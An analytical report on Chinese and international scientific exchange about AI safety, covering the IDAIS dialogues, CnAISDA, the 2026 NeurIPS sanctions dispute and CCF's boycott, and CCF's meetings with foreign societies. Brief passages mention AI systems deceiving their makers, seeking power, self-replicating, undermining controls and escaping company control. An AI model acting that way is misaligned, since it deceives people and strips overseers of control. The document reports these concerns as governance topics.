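Chinese and foreign scientists established a regular discussion of AI safety in these years, but outside the professional societies. The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) began near Oxford in October 2023, the same month that CCF and ACM discussed their seminars. The conveners were Yoshua Bengio of the Université de Montréal, Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua University in Beijing, and Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley. The Safe AI Forum, which takes no money from corporate AI laboratories, supports the meetings. Each of the first four meetings ended with a public statement in English and Chinese.

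| Meeting | What the statement called for |
|---|---|
| Near Oxford, October 2023 | Coordinated global action on AI safety research and governance |
| Beijing, March 2024 | A ban on AI systems that can copy or improve themselves autonomously, seek power, deceive their makers, or enable cyberattacks or the building of weapons of mass destruction |
| Venice, September 2024 | International agreements and institutions for AI emergencies, safety guarantees for advanced systems, and more money for research on safety and verification |
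| Shanghai, July 2025 | Compulsory safety evaluation and monitoring of advanced models, global limits that outsiders can verify, and systems that are safe by design |

The statements became more specific as the meetings went on. In Shanghai the participants discussed evidence that existing AI systems could deceive people and undermine their makers' controls. After the Beijing and Shanghai discussions, they presented their conclusions to senior Chinese officials and company executives. IDAIS says the officials in Beijing responded enthusiastically, but this is the organisers' own account and does not show that any policy changed.

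Some signatories of the IDAIS Beijing statement had links with CCF and ACM. Li Hang, ByteDance's head of research, signed it five months after CCF named Li the winner of the 2023 CCF-ACM award for AI. Zhang Peng, chief executive of the Chinese AI company Zhipu, also signed it and spoke at CNCC in 2025. Bengio, Yao and Geoffrey Hinton, who all signed in Beijing, had each won ACM's Turing Award. These links show only that some prominent people are active in both settings. Nothing suggests that the award led to Li's part in the dialogue, and IDAIS does not name CCF or ACM among the hosts of its meetings.

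IDAIS meets the definition of an exchange channel, since its meetings recur, have a stated subject and leave a record, but the scientists who sign its statements cannot bind a government or a company. Its participants are also a fairly small group, many of them already worried about AI, who could presumably agree more easily than a large membership. CCF and ACM could have reached many more working engineers through their conferences and magazines, so seminars between them would have done more than duplicate the dialogues.

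China also gained a more official representative for such talks in February 2025, when the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) launched alongside an AI summit in Paris. It described itself as China's counterpart to the AI safety institutes of Britain, the United States and other countries. In *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) found that CnAISDA's main job was to represent China abroad and that, unlike the British and American institutes, it did not test AI models itself. They considered its leaders' claims of government support credible, though its exact relationship with the government was unclear.

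CnAISDA is a network of existing institutions. Singer and colleagues divide them into leading academic institutions, government-backed research centres and research groups within China's industry ministry. CCF is a membership society, so it fits none of these types. The network's leading figures include the former vice foreign minister Fu Ying, the Tsinghua professor Xue Lan, who advises China's State Council, and Yao. All three had signed IDAIS statements, so people from the dialogues were now helping to represent China in more formal discussions.

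When Ioannidis visited CCF a month after CnAISDA's launch, foreign organisations that wanted to discuss AI safety with China already had a more obvious contact in CnAISDA. This may have made the subject seem less urgent to CCF and ACM, though neither has given it as a reason. But CnAISDA is concerned mainly with catastrophic risks from the most advanced AI. Professional societies are better placed to discuss the everyday duties of a programmer whose employer asks for something harmful.

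## The NeurIPS boycott, the governance initiative and the October meetings, 2026

In March 2026 CCF called on Chinese researchers to boycott NeurIPS (the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems), for much the same reason that it had broken with the IEEE Communications Society in 2019. NeurIPS, an American AI conference that began in 1987, is among the largest and most influential in the field. The NeurIPS Foundation, a non-profit corporation registered in California, runs it independently of ACM and IEEE.

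On 23 March the foundation released a handbook for that year's authors and reviewers. In it, the foundation said that US law prohibited it from providing "services", including peer review, editing and publishing, to people representing sanctioned institutions, and that it therefore could not accept their papers. To identify these institutions, it linked to a search tool run by the Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), the US Treasury office that enforces economic sanctions.

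Caixin's *Top AI Conference Tightens Sanctions Compliance, Snaring Chinese Tech Giants* (2026) reported that NeurIPS had never before explicitly tied submissions to sanctions. But according to Baptista, who covered the dispute for Reuters, NeurIPS had previously refused papers only from organisations on the Treasury's list of Specially Designated Nationals (SDNs). Perhaps it had not stated that rule explicitly to authors.

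### How the clause went beyond the law

OFAC's search tool covers several lists with very different legal effects. The strictest is the SDN list. OFAC freezes the assets of those on it, and US persons generally may not deal with them or provide them with services. Another list names companies that Washington links to China's military and surveillance industries. Its only legal effect is to bar US persons from trading the companies' publicly listed securities. Huawei and the chipmaker SMIC are on this second list, according to *The NeurIPS Sanctions Controversy* (2026), an analysis published on 28 March.

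A ban on trading a company's shares does not prohibit anyone from reviewing its engineers' papers. But NeurIPS's clause did not distinguish between the lists, so it would have excluded Huawei and SMIC without any legal need. The lists are easy to confuse, and an AI-generated summary attached to Caixin's report wrongly put Huawei, SMIC and three other Chinese technology companies on the SDN list. If they had been on that list, NeurIPS's later correction would not have helped them.

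It is less clear whether a conference must refuse papers even from SDNs. No court has ruled on whether peer review is a "service" under sanctions law, and the precedents are all imperfect.

In 2004 OFAC reversed a ruling that would have required journals to get permission to edit papers from countries under US trade embargoes. The Transmitter's *Neuroscience conference policy draws confusion, apology* reports that this allowed IEEE's journals to go on reviewing and copyediting work from Iran, Iraq, Cuba, Libya and Sudan. According to Caixin's summary, OFAC still regarded substantial rewriting, or co-writing a paper with a sanctioned party, as a possible violation. The decision concerned authors in embargoed countries, not people and organisations that the Treasury had sanctioned by name.

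A 2024 settlement involved a situation closer to a conference. OFAC accepted that letting sanctioned people speak at a public event was not a prohibited service, provided that no money changed hands and nobody gave them technical help. It stressed that the finding was narrow and specific to the facts. Sanctions law also exempts "informational materials", but the exemption covers finished works and may not cover help in producing them. Peer review is hard to classify under this exemption because reviewers comment on a complete manuscript, which the author then improves.

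### The boycott and the reversal

CCF issued its statement overnight on 25 March. It asked Chinese researchers not to submit papers to NeurIPS 2026 or serve as reviewers or area chairs, the senior reviewers who oversee the review of a group of papers. Some researchers declined roles over their own objections, including two at Tencent who turned down senior positions and Jiang Nan of the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign, who declined to review for the first time since 2020. Tan Zhi Xuan, a computer scientist at the National University of Singapore with no tie to a sanctioned institution, announced on 26 March that she would not review either.

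CAST, which supervises CCF, then took two measures. It stopped accepting its members' applications for funding to attend NeurIPS, and it would no longer count NeurIPS papers as representative achievements in its own evaluations. It offered the money instead for domestic conferences, or for foreign ones that "respect the rights and interests of Chinese academics". These measures reduced what researchers stood to gain from a NeurIPS paper, whereas CCF could only appeal to their principles. Baptista dates the funding decision to Friday 27 March, while *The NeurIPS Sanctions Controversy* dates both measures to 26 March.

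NeurIPS had good reason to worry about the boycott. Institutions in mainland China account for roughly 12 to 15 per cent of the papers it accepts, and The Economist estimates that about half of its 2025 papers involved someone with a Chinese academic background. The conference received more than 21,500 submissions that year and needed over 20,000 volunteer reviewers. It could have replaced papers from China with others, but a sudden loss of reviewers would have made its decisions worse.

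On 27 March the foundation apologised. NeurIPS (2026) said that its handbook had linked to a tool covering far more restrictions than the foundation had to follow, and blamed a miscommunication with its lawyers. It said it had never intended to go beyond its legal obligations.

The new rule, in NeurIPS's *Institutional Eligibility*, applies only to SDNs and to anyone NeurIPS "reasonably believes represents or is affiliated with an SDN". NeurIPS will consider papers from institutions that appear only on other lists. This was a real concession to companies such as Huawei, but "affiliated" still leaves NeurIPS much discretion over, for example, a university researcher with a part-time post at a sanctioned company. The page, which was meant to repair a legal mistake, also wrongly places OFAC in the State Department instead of the Treasury.

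The Chinese response probably made the NeurIPS foundation reverse course sooner and apologize more fully, even if it did not change the foundation's view of the law. The reversal came within two days of CCF's call for a boycott and, if Baptista's chronology is right, soon after CAST cut off funding. But NeurIPS said it was correcting an error, which it would have had reason to do whoever pointed it out, and researchers outside China were also objecting.

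NeurIPS's correction is less secure than IEEE's in 2019, which followed a clarification from the Commerce Department. OFAC had issued nothing comparable by the time NeurIPS changed its rule, so NeurIPS relies on its own reading of the law, which its lawyers could revise if OFAC became stricter.

It is unclear whether CCF ever formally withdrew its call. According to Caixin's summary, the call applied unless the rule changed, so the correction may have ended it without an announcement. CAST's measures were still in force on 28 March. In June, a Shanghai Jiao Tong University page that reproduces part of CCF's list of recommended conferences still had NeurIPS in the top class. This suggests that CCF had not removed it, though universities do not always update such pages promptly.

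At the end of November, people from Peking University and Ant Group, a Chinese financial technology company, were still on the organising committee for the conference, which runs from 6 to 12 December. The presence of a few committee members does not show how many ordinary authors followed CCF's advice. The number of Chinese submissions would be much better evidence.

### Legal caution and the case against exclusion

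The argument for caution is that the foundation is an American corporation, so the ban on serving SDNs applies to it wherever its authors live. If it misjudges an unsettled point of law, the foundation bears the penalty rather than the researchers who urged it to be bold. Its volunteers also cannot investigate every author's background across more than 20,000 submissions, but they can at least apply a simple rule tied to an official list. Lawyers who advise on such rules have a strong incentive to draw them too widely.

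Critics replied that the wide rule also had drawbacks. Anthony Zador, a neuroscientist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York, told The Transmitter that the original policy would have been "pointless and self-destructive". Tan objected that the rule would have unfairly penalised individual researchers for what she called arbitrary decisions by the US government. She welcomed the correction but still disliked academic publishing being "subject to unilateral U.S. control".

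Yasser Roudi of King's College London, who was born in Iran, accepted that organisers should not break the law, but thought NeurIPS could have told authors whether it had asked OFAC for exemptions for sanctioned institutions. If it had asked and failed, researchers would at least know that the government was responsible for the exclusion. That openness seems right to me. Applying would also have exposed the mistake about the lists, because an application for an exemption has to identify the restriction it is meant to lift.

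Roudi and Zador also favoured moving conferences out of the United States. That would help people who cannot get American visas to attend, but the sanctions rule would still apply. The main NeurIPS meeting in 2026 is in Sydney, and the rule covers it because the foundation is American. To avoid the rule, the organisers would have to move the foundation or hand the conference to a foreign organisation.

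CCF's own partners may follow the same rule, since NeurIPS said in its apology that its corrected policy was "consistent with that of ACM and IEEE". If so, objecting to every conference that refuses SDNs would have meant objecting to the societies with which CCF shares prizes and a congress. It is unclear whether ACM or the IEEE Computer Society commented on the dispute. Either could have helped explain how an American society can obey sanctions law while keeping its Chinese members.

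The boycott also had a downside for AI ethics, because NeurIPS requires researchers who submit papers to complete a checklist that covers research ethics and effects on society, and to follow the code of ethics in its handbook (NeurIPS, 2026). NeurIPS asks them to consider whether people could foreseeably use their technology to injure or kill, to discriminate, or to deceive. It refuses research whose main purpose is to make weapons more lethal, and its code prohibits using surveillance to predict people's race or sexuality.

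A researcher in Beijing who submits a paper therefore has to answer the same questions as one in Boston. None of CCF's known agreements with foreign societies requires this. The checklist puts questions about harm in front of thousands of people who build AI systems, and Chinese researchers who followed CCF's call gave that up for a year. It is hardly a dialogue, though, since an author can fill it in without talking to anyone, and nobody from a mainland Chinese institution sat on the foundation's board in 2025.

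### The April initiative

On 13 April, 17 days after NeurIPS apologised, CCF and 15 other societies affiliated with CAST issued a joint statement on AI governance. *Chinese scientific groups launch initiative on open, fair global AI governance* (2026), a report by China's state news agency Xinhua, gives the statement's official English title as "Initiative of the Global Science and Technology Society on AI Governance" but mentions no signatory from outside China. It is not known whether the drafters consulted ACM, the IEEE Computer Society or any other foreign society.

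The societies made human welfare the guiding principle of AI research and security the minimum requirement for both research and governance. ("Security" probably translates *anquan*, which can also mean safety.) They wanted scientists to tell the public about the state of the technology and its possible risks, and asked scientific societies everywhere to cooperate more across borders.

Few people working on AI safety would disagree with this, partly because it is so general. Xinhua's account does not list any tests AI systems should pass or any kinds of system developers should not build. The scientists at the International Dialogues on AI Safety had been much more specific in Beijing two years earlier.

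The societies were more pointed about fairness. They said all countries should take part equally in AI research and governance, and opposed "technological hegemony, academic barriers, exclusive 'small circles,'" and unreasonable monopolies. Chinese officials often use "small circles" for groupings led by the United States. Xinhua ended its report by recalling the NeurIPS boycott, and "academic barriers" fits the societies' complaint about the conference, though they may have begun drafting before the dispute.

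Fairness in NeurIPS's code is about whether a system treats people unequally, while the Chinese societies, at least in Xinhua's summary, mean that countries should have an equal say. The two ideas are compatible, but a researcher could satisfy the demand for equality among countries with a system that discriminates against people at home, and a country that shuts others out could still produce a system that treats every user fairly. Joint work on fairness would have to cover both.

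The initiative went further than CCF's agreements, which do not address these matters, by publicly committing the society to the view that scientific bodies share responsibility for governing AI. Liang Zheng, who directs Tsinghua University's research centre on AI governance, told Xinhua that such bodies should build consensus and define boundaries. However, CCF took this position with 15 other societies under the same supervisor, so it is difficult to know how much of it came from CCF's own members.

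### Safety on the programme in Hangzhou and Chengdu

CCF's domestic conferences gave AI safety a good deal of attention in 2026. In August it held a security conference in Hangzhou, where over a third of the forums concerned AI safety and security. It is unclear how many speakers came from abroad, so the conference is good evidence of interest within China but not of international exchange.

CNCC followed in Chengdu from 21 to 24 October, with more than 11,000 people registered. "AI safety and governance" was one of its 11 themes. 智东西's *2026中国计算机大会定了，12位院士演讲，腾讯阿里百度、小米京东都来了* (2026), a report from the press conference on 10 October, gave totals of 167 forums and 789 forum speakers. The organisers planned 42 of the forums as debates.

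After the opening talks on 22 October, CNCC held a plenary forum on the security of AI agents. According to China Science Daily, the speakers discussed how to verify an agent's identity and who is responsible for what it does. They also discussed safety testing, the design of networks and security systems for agents, and the risk that companies could lose control of agents after introducing them on a large scale. More forums on agent security and AI safety governance followed that afternoon.

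CCF put loss of control, a central worry in AI safety, before its whole congress rather than a specialist session. 李 and 王 (2026) reported in *2026中国计算机大会在成都开幕* that computing organisations from the United States, South Korea, Japan, Singapore and Hong Kong sent delegates, but none of these reports mentions a delegate on stage at the agents forum. Of the 16 invited speakers whom 智东西 named in advance, only two worked at universities outside China, Josef Kittler at Surrey and Fu Xiaoming at Göttingen.

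### The October meetings

CCF held separate meetings with six societies during the congress. The table gives the main points of the short summaries that CCF (2026) published on 3 November.

| Date | Society | Subjects and results in CCF's summary |
|---|---|---|
| 22 October | Singapore Computer Society | Youth employment, professional certification and services to companies under the impact of AI |
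| 23 October | IEEE Computer Society | Training of young engineers and reform of certification; agreement renewed |
| 23 October | IPSJ (Japan) | Exchange of young scholars, services for talent overseas, "AI-era society transformation" |
| 23 October | KIISE (South Korea) | Conferences and contact between experts; memorandum renewed |
| 24 October | ACM | Flexible cooperation, publishing, youth development and cross-language library search |
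| 24 October | Hong Kong Computer Society | Technology and youth exchange between Hong Kong and neighbouring Shenzhen |

None of the summaries lists ethics, safety or governance as a subject, but each is only a sentence or two long and may leave out some of what the societies discussed. The summaries of the Singaporean and Japanese meetings mention AI. The Singaporean meeting dealt with its effect on jobs and professional skills, which is at least a question about what the technology does to people. The phrase in the Japanese summary is ambiguous. CCF could have meant the transformation of society at large, or of learned societies such as itself and IPSJ, which have to decide what to offer members who can now ask an AI system instead. The second reading fits better with the other items, which all concern services to members.

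CCF and the IEEE Computer Society renewed their agreement almost exactly three years after the previous renewal, which suggests a three-year term. The renewal is also the clearest sign that the NeurIPS dispute did not spread to CCF's oldest foreign partner. The two societies agreed to hold joint forums, collaborate on conferences and recognise each other's professional certifications.

Mutual recognition may matter most for ethics, although CCF did not present it that way. Before two societies can accept each other's certificates, they have to compare what each requires of a qualified engineer. If the IEEE Computer Society's certificates require knowledge of its joint code with ACM, CCF would have to decide whether its own should require something similar. The societies could instead compare only technical skills, which would be easier to agree on.

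CCF described its meeting with ACM as a search for new opportunities "amid a complex international landscape", a common Chinese formula for political tension. CCF's summary does not define "flexible" cooperation, but it may mean arrangements that can survive that tension, such as online events or projects without a long formal agreement. The most concrete item was cross-language search in ACM's digital library. If it works well, a reader could search in Chinese and find English papers, including ACM's large literature on computing ethics. This could reach far more people than a meeting of presidents, and it would not require the societies to put ethics on an agenda.

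The summary of the ACM meeting does not mention the bilateral seminars that CCF had reported as a possibility in 2023. The joint forums with the IEEE Computer Society are now the closest equivalent, but CCF's summary does not give their subjects or a date for the first one.
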